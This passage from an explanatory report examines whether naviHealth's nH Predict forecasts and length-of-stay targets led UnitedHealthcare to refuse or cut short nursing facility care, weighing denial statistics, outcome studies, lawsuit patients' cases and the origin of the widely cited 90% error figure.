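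A written goal at naviHealth ties the employee's figure directly to patients' days in a facility, which makes the comparison weaker than it looks. In its *Order* (2026), the Minnesota court told the company to produce the case managers' records, but not those of every naviHealth employee.

The doctors' independence is still a safeguard, because a case manager anxious about the target can't end anyone's coverage and a careful doctor will send a weak referral back. But the doctor works from a file that the case manager has put together. A case manager who wants the stay to end can weaken the argument for continuing it without falsifying anything, for example by not calling a physical therapist who might have given a reason to continue.

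It is also unclear whether the doctors had their own length-of-stay goal. The company says their pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny, but they could still have had a goal measured in days. The company has agreed to produce the performance criteria for doctors who decide whether stays continue, which should answer the question.

naviHealth's own data could show whether the target changed when patients left. The goal tightened between 2022 and 2023, so the company could compare how far patients overran their forecasts in each year, after allowing for how sick they were. If the target had no effect, the pattern of overruns should look much the same in both years. If it did, long overruns should have become rarer in 2023. A more telling sign would be case managers who were over the limit partway through a year and whose later patients then left sooner than similar patients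 of colleagues who were comfortably under it.

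## What denial rates and outcome studies show

naviHealth has not released the records that would show whether its 1% target shortened stays, so outsiders have had to work with less direct statistics. Senate investigators and a federal inspector general have counted how often insurers refused to let patients into a facility. Health researchers have compared patients in Medicare Advantage with similar patients in traditional Medicare. Nobody in either group set out to measure the effect of nH Predict, and their numbers can only rule some explanations in or out.

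### Refused admissions, 2019 to 2022

Staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained denial figures that insurers don't have to give Medicare. They asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS how many prior authorization requests they received and refused each year from 2019 to 2022 for each type of facility. They read the figures alongside more than 280,000 pages of the companies' internal documents and published the results in October 2024.

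UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for care in post-acute facilities in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Over the same years, its refusal rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. These rates count refusals before any appeal.

| Year | Skilled nursing facilities | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term acute care hospitals | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 8.7% |
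| 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 16.3% |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 22.7% |

The staff stressed the ninefold rise in the denial rate for nursing facilities, which was so large partly because the starting rate was so low. Denial rates rose by 11 percentage points for nursing facilities, 28 for rehabilitation hospitals and 30 for long-term acute care hospitals.

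UnitedHealthcare refused an estimated 52,000 more requests in 2022 than in 2019, based on these rates and the request counts in the staff's appendix. About 31,000 of the extra refusals were for nursing facilities and 21,000 for the two kinds of hospital.

Those 21,000 are hard to attribute to the model, because naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of hospital, according to Druga's sworn declaration. If that was also true in 2022, something else increased refusals at those hospitals, such as a stricter reading of Medicare's criteria, and it probably also caused some of the rise in nursing facility refusals.

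UnitedHealthcare initially approved about 212,000 requests for nursing facilities in 2019 and about 238,000 in 2022, even though its refusal rate rose. Its membership also grew, so a typical member's chance of getting in may still have fallen.

### Other explanations for the rise

The staff write that refusals for nursing facilities accelerated once naviHealth began managing them, and the biggest jump did come in 2022, which they count as naviHealth's first full year. But the rate had already risen from 1.4% to 4.1% in 2020, when naviHealth was probably working for UnitedHealthcare in only a few states. If those states supplied a tenth of the requests and the rate elsewhere stayed at 1.4%, naviHealth would have had to refuse about 28% of requests in its states to produce that rise, more than double the national rate in 2022. Unless naviHealth was already working in more states than the evidence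 suggests, UnitedHealthcare had begun refusing more requests without its help.

The 2019 rate is also a poor baseline because UnitedHealthcare began requiring prior authorization for these admissions only that year. Some of the later increase may come from the requirement taking effect.

The pandemic is a less likely explanation. CMS loosened admission rules from March 2020 to May 2023, which should have lowered refusals. Humana suspended prior authorization for nursing facilities in parts of the country, and its refusal rate fell from 7.1% to 4.5% in 2020, while UnitedHealthcare's rose. Crowded hospitals may have sent UnitedHealthcare more requests for patients who didn't clearly qualify. The staff found no sign that Medicare Advantage members had become less likely to need this care.

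In early 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered another automated tool, an "auto authorization model" that sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. Minutes from April 2021 show that early tests led to faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning a higher denial rate. According to the minutes, the rate rose because reviewers found evidence against requests that they had missed the first time. The committee tentatively approved the model in May. It had already approved a separate tool that directs reviewers to relevant passages in medical records, which had saved six to ten minutes per request in tests.

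The staff don't show that the company used either tool on requests for nursing facilities. The overall refusal rate also held steady, so it is unlikely that a general-purpose tool was raising refusals across the board. The cause is more likely something specific to post-acute care, such as naviHealth or a decision by UnitedHealthcare to review this care more strictly, whoever did the reviewing.

The other two insurers' refusal rates offer a rough check on naviHealth's effect. Humana had used naviHealth since August 2017, under a contract that uses the model's earlier name, LiveSafe. Its refusal rate for nursing facilities was lower in 2022 (6.3%) than in 2019 (7.1%), so hiring naviHealth doesn't by itself raise refusal rates, though the staff don't say how many of Humana's requests naviHealth handled. CVS refused between 18% and 20% every year, more than UnitedHealthcare at its peak.

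CVS also illustrates why refusal rates are a poor guide to what happens after admission. In April 2021 it began using a different AI product, Post-Acute Analytics, to spend less on nursing facilities. Within seven months it expected an expanded version to save more than $77 million over three years. Yet its refusal rate for those facilities barely changed, from 19.0% in 2020 to 19.7% in 2022.

### What the internal documents add

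A January 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation about naviHealth is the document that most closely ties nH Predict to admissions. One slide follows a hypothetical patient from the hospital onward, with notes on what to "SAY" and what to "KNOW". According to the "KNOW" notes, a case manager runs nH Predict while the patient is in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement, and then issues the authorization.

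The notes describe a second group of patients, whose hospitals or doctors had agreed to bear the cost of recovery. For them, the case manager works with the hospital's discharge planners to "influence" where the patient goes.

The subcommittee's staff could not establish who wrote the notes or for whom, so UnitedHealthcare may be right that they contain a mistake. But the company's objection that nH Predict did not decide admissions does not contradict the notes, which describe a person authorizing the placement after consulting the model about which placement is best.

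The notes also differ from Druga's sworn account that reviewers ran the reports when referring a request to a doctor. In the notes, the report comes first, for patients whom the case manager then approves. If the notes are right, the model could have steered patients toward one kind of care without anyone denying care. That would also weaken the comparison with rehabilitation hospitals, because a tool for choosing the best placement would be relevant to those requests too.

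The presentation also promoted naviHealth's reviews of home health care as a way to save money by reducing the number of visits. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many home health requests as in 2021. The staff suspected that the company was moving patients from facilities to their homes, but had no data on how many of these patients it had first denied facility care.

UnitedHealthcare gave several other reasons. It had begun requiring prior authorization for some home visits that hadn't needed it before, and CMS had changed the unit of payment from 60 days to 30. The company also said that patients had come to prefer care at home, partly because of the pandemic, and that some wanted to avoid the co-payment for longer facility stays. The prior authorization requirement is the most convincing of these reasons, since naviHealth was extending its home health reviews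 state by state in 2022. CMS changed the payment unit in January 2020 and the co-payment rule dates from 1983, so neither explains a jump in 2022.

According to other emails, UnitedHealthcare employees met on 7 December 2022 to discuss an artificial intelligence and machine learning "opportunity" for naviHealth. A director of clinical value described the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process", to avoid appeals and reversals. The employees discussed collecting better clinical information at the start and identifying cases likely to be appealed so that staff could act on them sooner.

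At a follow-up meeting on 9 January 2023, the group noted that patients often appealed and often won. A naviHealth employee said one cause was that about 15% of naviHealth's requests still came through UnitedHealthcare's general website. That site lacked the checklist on naviHealth's own site, so staff more often had to go back to the facility for missing information. The meeting ended with the question of whether machine learning could flag new cases that resembled past appeals.

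Whether the idea was benign depends on how the company would have used the flags. A flag that prompted employees to obtain missing therapy notes would spare a patient a wrongful refusal and an appeal. But a company could also use the flags to approve only the patients who were likely to appeal, and keep refusing equally deserving patients who weren't. The staff thought the emails suggested an interest in likely appeals rather than in wrongful refusals generally. That is a fair reading of the closing question, but less so of the discussion about checklists, which would help every applicant. The tool was an idea under discussion in the emails, and the staff did not report that anyone built it.

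### Refusals after the forecasts stopped

The inspector general of the federal health department later collected figures for June 2024. According to the company, reviewers had by then gone a year without running nH Predict reports on admission requests. New federal coverage rules had also been in force for five months.

UnitedHealthcare refused 12.9% of nursing facility requests that month, according to a July 2026 letter to the company from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The rate for 2022 was almost the same, at 12.6%. The comparison is crude because it sets one month against a whole year and omits 2023. Still, if the forecasts had been a major cause of refusals, the rate would probably have dropped after reviewers stopped running them, especially since stricter rules and bad publicity should also have lowered it.

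The senators wrote that the rise from 12.6% to 12.9% would mean thousands of additional refusals a year. At the 2022 volume of requests, it would mean about 800. Their broader claim that the problem had, "if anything, intensified" doesn't fit UnitedHealthcare's figures for the more expensive facilities either. Its refusal rate fell from 71.4% in 2022 to 66% in June 2024 for rehabilitation hospitals, and from 83.7% to 71% for long-term acute care hospitals, according to *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* (Snowbeck, 2026). Both rates are still very high, and well above the 41% and 42% at 16 smaller insurers.

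HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) separates naviHealth's decisions from those of other reviewers, which the Senate figures don't do. NaviHealth handled half of all nursing facility requests to 19 insurers and refused 14% of those it handled. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves refused 11%, and other contractors refused 9%. Harder cases or stricter reviewers could explain a gap of that size. The insurers later reversed almost all of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

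naviHealth stood out more for its treatment of people who already lived in nursing homes. It refused them skilled care more than three times as often as it refused other members, and nearly 50% more often than other insurers refused such residents. These refusals came seven months after naviHealth told its nurses and therapists that they could approve permanent residents without a doctor. Dropping the rule evidently did not bring naviHealth into line with other insurers, and nH Predict can hardly be the reason if reviewers had stopped using it for admissions.

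Snowbeck reported that UnitedHealth Group did not comment when the inspector general's findings came out. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, said the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care. That is a reasonable argument for reviewing requests but doesn't explain why one contractor refuses more of them than another. In November 2026, UnitedHealth finished a review of its medical policies and found minor problems in how it writes them. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, noted that the review did not cover how staff apply the policies.

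These counts exclude stays that the insurer cut short. Blumenthal and Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare for data on those stays from 2023 onward, including how many notices of non-coverage nursing facility patients received and how long they had stayed before the notice. Those figures would be directly relevant to the 1% target, which began in 2023.

### Whether shorter stays harm patients

Even if naviHealth did shorten stays, patients might have been no worse off. Traditional Medicare long paid nursing facilities by the day, and paid more for patients who got more therapy, which gave facilities a reason to extend stays. Some of the days that a private insurer cuts may therefore have done patients little good.

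Hip fractures are a good place to test this, since most people who break a hip go to a nursing facility afterward. Kumar, Rahman and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes*, compared 75,554 Medicare Advantage patients with 211,296 in traditional Medicare who entered a facility between 2011 and mid-2015. They expected the Medicare Advantage patients to do worse. These patients stayed 5.1 fewer days and received 463 fewer minutes of therapy in the first 40 days, nearly eight hours less. But they did slightly better on several measures:

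- Their rate of return to hospital within 30 days was 1.2 percentage points lower.
- Their rate of becoming long-term nursing home residents was 0.6 points lower.
- Their rate of successful discharge, meaning that they went home within 100 days and stayed out of institutions for at least 30 more, was 3.2 points higher.

The comparison could be biased if healthier people choose private plans, and the Medicare Advantage patients were in fact younger and had less cognitive impairment. To adjust for this, Kumar and colleagues gave more weight to patients in each group who resembled those in the other, and compared patients within the same facility. After the weighting, death rates at six months and at one year were the same in both groups, which is some evidence that the groups were similarly ill. But weighting can only balance characteristics that are in the records, which don't include, for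 example, whether a patient has family living nearby.

Vincent Mor, one of the authors, was a paid consultant to naviHealth and chaired its Scientific Advisory Board, according to a disclosure in *Potentially More Out of Reach*, a later paper on home health care by Fashaw-Walters, Rahman and colleagues. The disclosure doesn't establish whether Mor already held these positions in 2018, and the analysis uses government data that other researchers can obtain.

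Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, tried harder to deal with the selection problem by using the growth of Medicare Advantage between 2015 and 2021. They used statistical matching to find people in private plans in 2021 who would probably have stayed in traditional Medicare in 2015, and matched them to similar patients who were in traditional Medicare that year. They then compared the change in this group's results between the two years with the change among people who seemed likely to choose traditional Medicare in either year. They call the first group the Medicare Advantage group, although its 2015 members had traditional Medicare.

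The average nursing facility stay fell from 39.6 to 21.5 days in the Medicare Advantage group and from 35.5 to 26.2 days in the traditional Medicare group. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, Roy and colleagues attributed a reduction of 6.3 days to Medicare Advantage. Compared with the traditional Medicare group, readmissions in the Medicare Advantage group fell by 1.5 percentage points more, and the share of nursing facility patients who regained some independence in daily activities rose by 2.7 points more. The death rate rose slightly in both groups, but by 0.3 points less in the Medicare Advantage group.

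Two large studies with different methods link Medicare Advantage to stays five or six days shorter and to outcomes that are no worse on average. This is the best evidence in UnitedHealth's favor on the question of harm, and critics of short stays need to answer it. But it has several weaknesses as a defense of naviHealth.

The readmission and death rates in Roy and colleagues' study cover all patients discharged from hospital, only about 16% of whom went to a nursing facility in 2021. If shorter stays had raised readmissions among nursing facility patients by three percentage points, the overall rate would have risen by about half a point, which an improvement among the other 84% could easily hide. The finding on daily activities is more relevant because it covers nursing facility patients alone, but it covers them only until they leave the facility or until 30 days have passed, so it misses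 falls after they go home.

The matching was also imperfect. In the Medicare Advantage group, 38% of the 2015 patients were white, compared with 72% of the 2021 patients. The share who also had Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, fell from 44% to 21%. Roy and colleagues adjusted for both. But a group that changed that much probably also changed in ways the data don't include, and a better-off group would tend to recover better whatever its insurer did.

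Both sets of researchers measured how long patients stayed, which can differ from how long insurers paid. Jim, the 81-year-old whose coverage ended on day 18, paid to stay until day 25. In data like these he would count as a 25-day stay, and any benefit from the seven days he paid for would count in favor of Medicare Advantage. So the studies probably understate how much coverage the insurers cut.

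### Other settings and patients

The evidence is less favorable for care at home, where an insurer that shortens facility stays sends many of its patients. *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes* (Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues, 2024) compared about 107,000 Medicare Advantage patients with 178,000 in traditional Medicare. The Medicare Advantage patients had fewer visits from nurses, therapists and aides. They were more likely to be living in the community when their care ended, but less likely to have improved in self-care or mobility. Roy and colleagues found the reverse, with more Medicare Advantage home health patients improving. Prusynski and colleagues compared patients during a single period, which leaves more room for differences in who joins each program to affect the results. Their finding still deserves some weight, because therapy is supposed to restore self-care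 and mobility.

Cao, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Differences in Inpatient Rehabilitation Services*, studied more than a million admissions to rehabilitation hospitals and found that Medicare Advantage patients went home more often after a stroke or hip fracture than traditional Medicare patients. But their stays were only about 1% shorter, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of cutting a stay by a week.

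One way around the selection problem is to compare places instead of people. *Medicare Advantage enrollment and outcomes of post-acute nursing home care* followed dementia patients in counties where private plans were growing, so that it mattered less which patients had joined one. For each 10-point rise in the private plans' share of a county's Medicare enrollment, the rate of successful discharge rose by about 0.7 points, but neither deaths within a year nor the number of days in nursing homes clearly changed. The results suggest that the growth of private plans did not harm dementia patients overall, but they can't settle whether shorter stays are safe for them.

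### The missing study of naviHealth

No independent researcher seems to have published a comparison of naviHealth's patients with similar patients whose stays someone else reviewed. Perhaps the closest work on such contractors is *Characterizing Medicare Advantage Approaches to Providing Postacute Home Health* (Gadbois, Daus and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 18 leaders of private plans and care management companies. Most said they left the choice of setting to patients. Others were more involved but denied that they "steer" anyone. These leaders have reasons to describe their work that way, and the interviews did not measure patients' recovery.

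The large comparisons average results across many insurers, and their data end too early. The patients in Kumar and colleagues' study entered nursing facilities years before naviHealth worked for UnitedHealthcare. Roy and colleagues' data stop in 2021, before the 3% goal of 2022 and the 1% goal of 2023.

Averages can also hide harm to the patients at the center of the dispute. In a hypothetical example, an insurer shortens 100 stays by six days each. Eighty-five of the patients were ready to leave, and leaving early spares four of them a readmission, for instance by preventing an infection they would have caught in the facility. The other 15 still needed daily skilled care, and three of them are readmitted because they left too soon. The overall readmission rate falls by one percentage point, even though 15 people lost care that Medicare owed them.

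A direct study is feasible because nursing facilities must file a standard assessment for every patient, whoever the insurer is, that records the dates of the stay and the patient's abilities at the start and end. If UnitedHealthcare published the date on which naviHealth took over in each state, researchers could compare its members' stays before and after, using other insurers' members in the same facilities to account for general trends. If they also had the dates on the notices of non-coverage, they could look at what happened to patients who left on or near the last day of coverage, since these are the people whom an early cut-off would have hurt.

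## Patients whose coverage ended, and the 90% error claim

The Minnesota lawsuit is about eight patients, whereas the large studies average over hundreds of thousands of stays. UnitedHealthcare refused two of the eight admission to a nursing facility, and the other six were already in one when coverage ended. By September 2026, when UnitedHealth Group filed its latest answer, six of the eight had died. Only Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner were still suing in their own names.

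The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* of April 2024 sets out the patients' allegations. UnitedHealth denies them, and no court has yet decided which are true.

### Lokken, Kell and Clemens

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in Wisconsin on 5 May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. He was so weak that his doctor recommended hospice care, and he entered a nursing facility as a hospice resident six days later. After a month without physical activity, he began to improve. In late June an orthopedic doctor removed his splint and cleared him to put weight on the leg in a boot, and he started physical therapy. UnitedHealthcare paid for the stay from 1 July and stopped on or around 20 July, after 19 days, saying that a longer stay was not medically necessary.

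The plaintiffs say that Lokken's therapists were still recording weakness and wanted intensive therapy to continue, and that nobody at the company read their notes. The company rejected his appeal in a letter around 1 August, on the ground that he could feed himself and needed little help with washing. If the lawyers report those reasons fairly, the reasons are beside the point, because feeding oneself has little to do with whether a man relearning to walk needs daily therapy.

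Lokken's family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in the facility on 17 July 2023. UnitedHealth would not owe all of that even if its reviewers were wrong. Under Medicare's 100-day limit, Lokken could have had about 81 more covered days, and only while he still needed daily skilled care. That is a little over a fifth of the time his family paid for.

Glennette Kell, of Oregon, fell on 24 August 2023 and bent her left knee so far back that she damaged an artery. Surgeons immobilized the leg with a rigid frame held by four pins. Her doctor expected her to need about three months in a nursing facility. She entered one on 30 August, and on 14 September the company told her that payment would end two days later.

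Kell appealed to KePRO (now Acentra Health), the Quality Improvement Organization for her state. KePRO ruled in her favor on 27 September, a day after the company had sent her a second denial letter. She received another notice on 5 October and appealed again. This time KePRO decided that she no longer needed skilled care, and it confirmed that decision on 24 October. Kell still couldn't walk and stayed on, paying about $10,000 herself. When surgeons removed the frame in November, her doctor referred her to a nursing facility again, but she went home because she expected more denials.

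It is unclear what changed between KePRO's two rulings, since the frame was on her leg throughout. Perhaps there was little daily therapy to give her until the frame came off. Medicare doesn't cover a stay just because the patient can't walk or has nobody to help at home. According to Acentra Health's *Webinar Questions and Answers* (2026), even a real lack of caregivers doesn't turn ordinary help into skilled care. But that reasoning would have applied in September too.

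Carol Clemens, of Minnesota, collapsed on 2 December 2023 with methemoglobinemia, a condition in which the blood carries too little oxygen. She moved to a nursing facility on 18 December, and her doctor prescribed speech, occupational and physical therapy until about 18 January. On 28 December the company told her that coverage would end on 2 January. She appealed to Livanta, another Quality Improvement Organization, and lost the next day. According to the plaintiffs, she couldn't eat solid food, speak more than a few words or walk without help.

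Clemens went home on 3 January, fell on 6 January, and went to the emergency room with a severe brain bleed on 9 January. The plaintiffs blame the fall on her early discharge. They describe the bleed as traumatic, which would fit a fall three days earlier, but elsewhere in the complaint they call it a second stroke, a term that normally wouldn't cover a bleed caused by injury. She might also have fallen had she stayed in the facility, but a fall at home is exactly the risk of discharging someone who can't walk alone. After the hospital she returned to the facility, the company paid for 16 days, and she lost two more appeals.

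### Judith Sullivan

KFF Health News reported the case of Judith Sullivan, a UnitedHealthcare member who is not part of the lawsuit, and interviewed the administrator of the Connecticut nursing home that treated her. Sullivan was 76 and recovering from major surgery in March 2023 when the insurer told her she was well enough to go home. She could walk only a few feet, with one therapist behind her and another beside her. She could not climb the stairs to her front door, she needed help with a colostomy bag, and her surgical wound needed a new dressing every day. Her medical team kept her for another 18 days, and the bill was $10,406.36.

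Sullivan had a copy of her nH Predict report, which the complaint doesn't have for any plaintiff. Neither the report nor the denial notice mentioned the wound care or the stairs. The omission from the notice is more serious because the notice explains a decision about her, while the report only forecasts how patients like her tend to do. Parts of the notice were identical to one that a Wisconsin insurer had sent to another patient. Form letters are normal in insurance and don't prove that nobody read the file, but a letter that omits the reasons a patient is still in care is of little use to her.

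UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth did not answer detailed questions about her case. She lost two appeals and took the case to an administrative law judge, who ruled for the insurer although it sent nobody to the hearing.

### Whether a forecast fixed the end date

No public information links the end of any plaintiff's coverage to a predicted length of stay. The complaint includes no such prediction for any of the eight plaintiffs, and KFF Health News did not publish the number of days in Sullivan's report.

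Payment ended, or was due to end, after about 19 days for Lokken, 17 for Kell, 15 for Clemens and 13 for Jackie Martin, another plaintiff. The few forecasts that have become public are similar, at about 14 to 18 days. The end dates may reflect the forecasts, but they would also cluster this way if case managers closely reviewed every patient after two weeks. Only the patients' own nH Predict reports, which the company has, could show which explanation is right.

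The clearest matches between a forecast and an end date involve another insurer, Security Health Plan. Ken Drost, 87, was in a Wisconsin nursing home after hip surgery in February 2023 when the insurer moved to end his coverage after 16 days, the number naviHealth had predicted. He paid $2,624 to stay another week and lost two appeals, but got his money back when the insurer gave in just before the third hearing. Security Health Plan also covered Frances Walter, whose stay was forecast at 16.6 days and whose coverage stopped on the 17th day. Neither match is evidence about what happened to UnitedHealthcare's members.

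Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, stated as fact in September 2026 that an algorithm determined that Lokken was done after about 19 days. That may be true, but so far the plaintiffs only allege it, without a forecast to support it.

### Where the 90% came from

The most repeated number in the dispute is the 90% error rate attributed to nH Predict. It circulated as breaking news again in September 2026, which is why Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traced it to the lawsuit and to the share of challenged denials that were reversed.

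In the complaint's first paragraph, the plaintiffs say that the company knows its model has a 90% error rate. They give the basis in paragraph 47, where they allege "upon information and belief" that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, either inside the company or before administrative law judges. They cite no source for this. In the next sentence, which is about prior authorization, they cite a statement by Senator Blumenthal that insurers reverse over 80% of refusals on appeal.

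Even if the 90% figure were reliable, it would not be the model's error rate. nH Predict forecasts a number of days, so its errors are differences in days, and a reversed denial doesn't show how large they were. If an insurer always stopped paying on the predicted day, many patients would still need care and should win their appeals, even if the forecast were a perfectly accurate average. The reversals would measure the harm of using an average as a cut-off, which is arguably a better accusation than model error.

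The other problem is that the 90% figure can only describe denials that someone challenged. The plaintiffs write that over 90% of "patient claim denials" are reversed, but that can't be literally true if only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, as they also write.

The 0.2% figure comes from a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Those plans mostly cover people under 65. The study does not cover Medicare Advantage or nursing facilities, so it is the wrong source for a claim about either.

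### How many people appeal refusals

Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, in full or in part, according to KFF's annual analysis, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those, at least in part. The share appealed was 11.7% in 2023 and 7.5% in 2019. The 2024 appeal rate is more than fifty times the rate implied by the plaintiffs' figure.

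These figures combine nursing facility requests with scans, drugs and everything else. HHS OIG examined nursing facility requests separately for June 2024. Patients appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals. The reversal rate was 97% for refusals that naviHealth had issued. UnitedHealth's own plans reversed 99.7%, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

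The 97% figure covers admissions refused more than a year after naviHealth says it stopped running forecasts for such cases. If that sworn account is true, nH Predict wasn't involved, so the 97% can't be its error rate.

A reversed refusal also wasn't necessarily wrong. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the documents to justify the care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another reason for reversals. If the insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an outside reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it simpler to approve the care.

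That second explanation probably accounts for only part of it. The outside review also covers long-term acute care hospitals, yet insurers reversed only 36% of the appealed refusals there. In 2025 the outside reviewer received 2,682 of those cases and sided with the patient in two, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026). The simplest reading is that insurers reverse refusals only when they expect to lose the outside review. If so, a 97% reversal rate means that naviHealth's nursing facility refusals were mostly weak, or at least looked weak once someone sent the full records. Insurers may also be more willing to reverse these refusals because a nursing facility stay costs less.

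Appeals rarely succeed after an insurer upholds its denial. The Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals* reports success rates at the independent second level of about 3% overall and about 4% for nursing home services in 2022.

### What 1,000 denials can show

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 120 of them, and 96 of the appeals succeed, which is roughly in line with KFF's percentages. Suppose also that every appeal was decided correctly.

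Suppose patients appeal 120 of an insurer's 1,000 denials, and the appeals show that 96 were wrong and 24 were right. Nobody has checked the other 880. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.6% (96 denials), if all of those were right, to 97.6% (976 denials), if all of them were wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow that range.

The 80% success rate probably doesn't apply to all 1,000 denials, because people who appeal differ from people who don't. Patients with strong cases and an experienced social worker are more likely to appeal, so the denials that weren't appealed would be wrong less often. If 30% of those 880 were wrong, the total would be 264 plus 96 wrong denials, or 36%. But patients who are confused, exhausted or alone are less likely to appeal, and some of them will have the strongest need for care.

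We can learn very little about the overall error rate from the plaintiffs' two figures. If 0.2% of denials were appealed and 90% of those were reversed, appeals would show that fewer than two denials in 1,000 were wrong and would leave 998 unexamined.

The same arithmetic is more useful for the inspector general's data. If patients appealed 18% of nursing facility refusals and won 95% of the time, then at least 17% of all the refusals were wrong, or about one in six. This minimum assumes that the reversals were correct, but it assumes nothing about the refusals that weren't appealed. Finding the actual rate would require independent doctors to review a random sample of those unappealed refusals.

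### Appeals against ending a stay

Lokken, Kell, Clemens and Sullivan were fighting decisions to end stays that had already begun. Appeals of those decisions go to a Quality Improvement Organization, and insurers don't include them in the prior authorization data. In 2022, Medicare's regulator could not tell KFF Health News how many members' stays the plans had cut off or how many of those patients had won their appeals.

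The best figures come from Acentra Health, which hears these appeals in 29 states. Acentra reported in *Case Review Connections* (2024) that its reviewers disagreed with 42% of the notices sent to Medicare Advantage patients who appealed from May to July 2024, compared with 37% for traditional Medicare. The American College of Physician Advisors, citing an Acentra webinar, reported that reviewers sided with the patient in 48% of Medicare Advantage cases in the year to April 2025.

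| Decision appealed | Period | Share appealed | Share reversed | Who reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage refusals of prior authorization | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | Insurer |
| Refused nursing facility admission, 19 insurers | June 2024 | 18% | 95% | Insurer |
| The same, issued by naviHealth | June 2024 | Not published | 97% | Insurer |
| Ended nursing facility stay, Medicare Advantage, 29 states | May 2024 to April 2025 | Not published | 48% | Quality Improvement Organization |

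Decisions to end a stay are reversed about half as often as refused admissions. An outside reviewer who hears these cases every day agrees with the insurer about as often as with the patient. So the 90% figure is most clearly wrong for decisions to end a stay, which is where naviHealth still uses the forecast.

*Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* found an even lower rate at one nursing facility. It followed every patient there who appealed a discharge between March 2024 and March 2025. Of 453 admissions, 47 patients appealed and 11 of them won, or 23%. Twenty of the 47 had traditional Medicare. The sample is small and comes from a single facility, but it suggests that the rate varies a good deal from place to place.

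The small gap between 42% and 37% weakens the plaintiffs' argument. In traditional Medicare, no insurer runs a forecast and the facility usually decides when coverage ends, yet reviewers overrule those notices almost as often. A high reversal rate therefore doesn't show that an algorithm was involved.

Medicare Advantage members appealed far more often, though. In the same quarter, they made up 52% of Medicare patients in Acentra's area but 88% of its nursing facility appeals, or about seven times as many appeals per member as in traditional Medicare. The full-year figures (93% of appeals and 51.6% of patients) put the ratio at about twelve. Repeat appeals account for some of the gap, but not much. Acentra Health's *Case Review Connections* (2025) also reported that stays averaged 26 days for Medicare Advantage patients and 39 for the others. Private plans seem to send many more notices and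 to send them earlier, but each notice seems only slightly more likely to be wrong.

Traditional Medicare isn't a neutral standard here either. The American College of Physician Advisors observed that traditional Medicare patients most often leave on day 20, just before the co-payment starts. An end date that follows the payment rules in this way is no more closely tied to recovery than one that follows a forecast.

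In a focused review of Medicare Advantage cases, Acentra also found that 92% of patients still needed skilled nursing or therapy when they received the notice. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) relies heavily on this figure, which is hard to reconcile with reviewers siding with 48%. Either the focused review drew on unusually strong cases, or it counted patients who needed some skilled care but not the daily, facility-based care that Medicare's test requires. Until Acentra explains the difference, the 48% is the safer number because it counts rulings.

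None of Acentra's percentages separates UnitedHealthcare or naviHealth from other insurers.

### The plaintiffs who lost

Of the six plaintiffs whose stays the company stopped covering, only Martin seems never to have lost an appeal. Frank Perry lost several appeals and won two over five stays between spring 2023 and early 2024. Clemens lost all three of her appeals.

This is a strong point for UnitedHealth. An independent body reviewed Clemens's records and agreed that she no longer qualified. If the denial was right, it's hard to say what she lost by it, whatever software was involved.

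The plaintiffs have a reasonable answer on the law and a weaker one on the facts. Their contract claim is that UnitedHealthcare promised its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A correct result reached in the wrong way would still break that promise, though the damages might be small. On the facts, they can argue that the reviewers sometimes get it wrong. Livanta rejected Clemens's first appeal within about a day, and eleven days later she was in the emergency room. But a bad outcome doesn't prove that she needed daily skilled care on 29 December, and a reviewer working that fast could also make mistakes in the patient's favor.

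Neither side can treat the reviewers as reliable only when they agree with it. If UnitedHealth relies on the rulings against Clemens, it also has to accept the two in Martin's favor.

### A new notice after each win

Jackie Martin broke his back in a fall at home in Tennessee on 16 April 2023 and entered a nursing facility five days later. On 2 May the company gave notice that payment would end on 4 May. He appealed, and KePRO ruled that he needed more care. His son then spoke to naviHealth employees on a conference call to try to stop further notices. According to the complaint, they told him that the weekly notices would continue.

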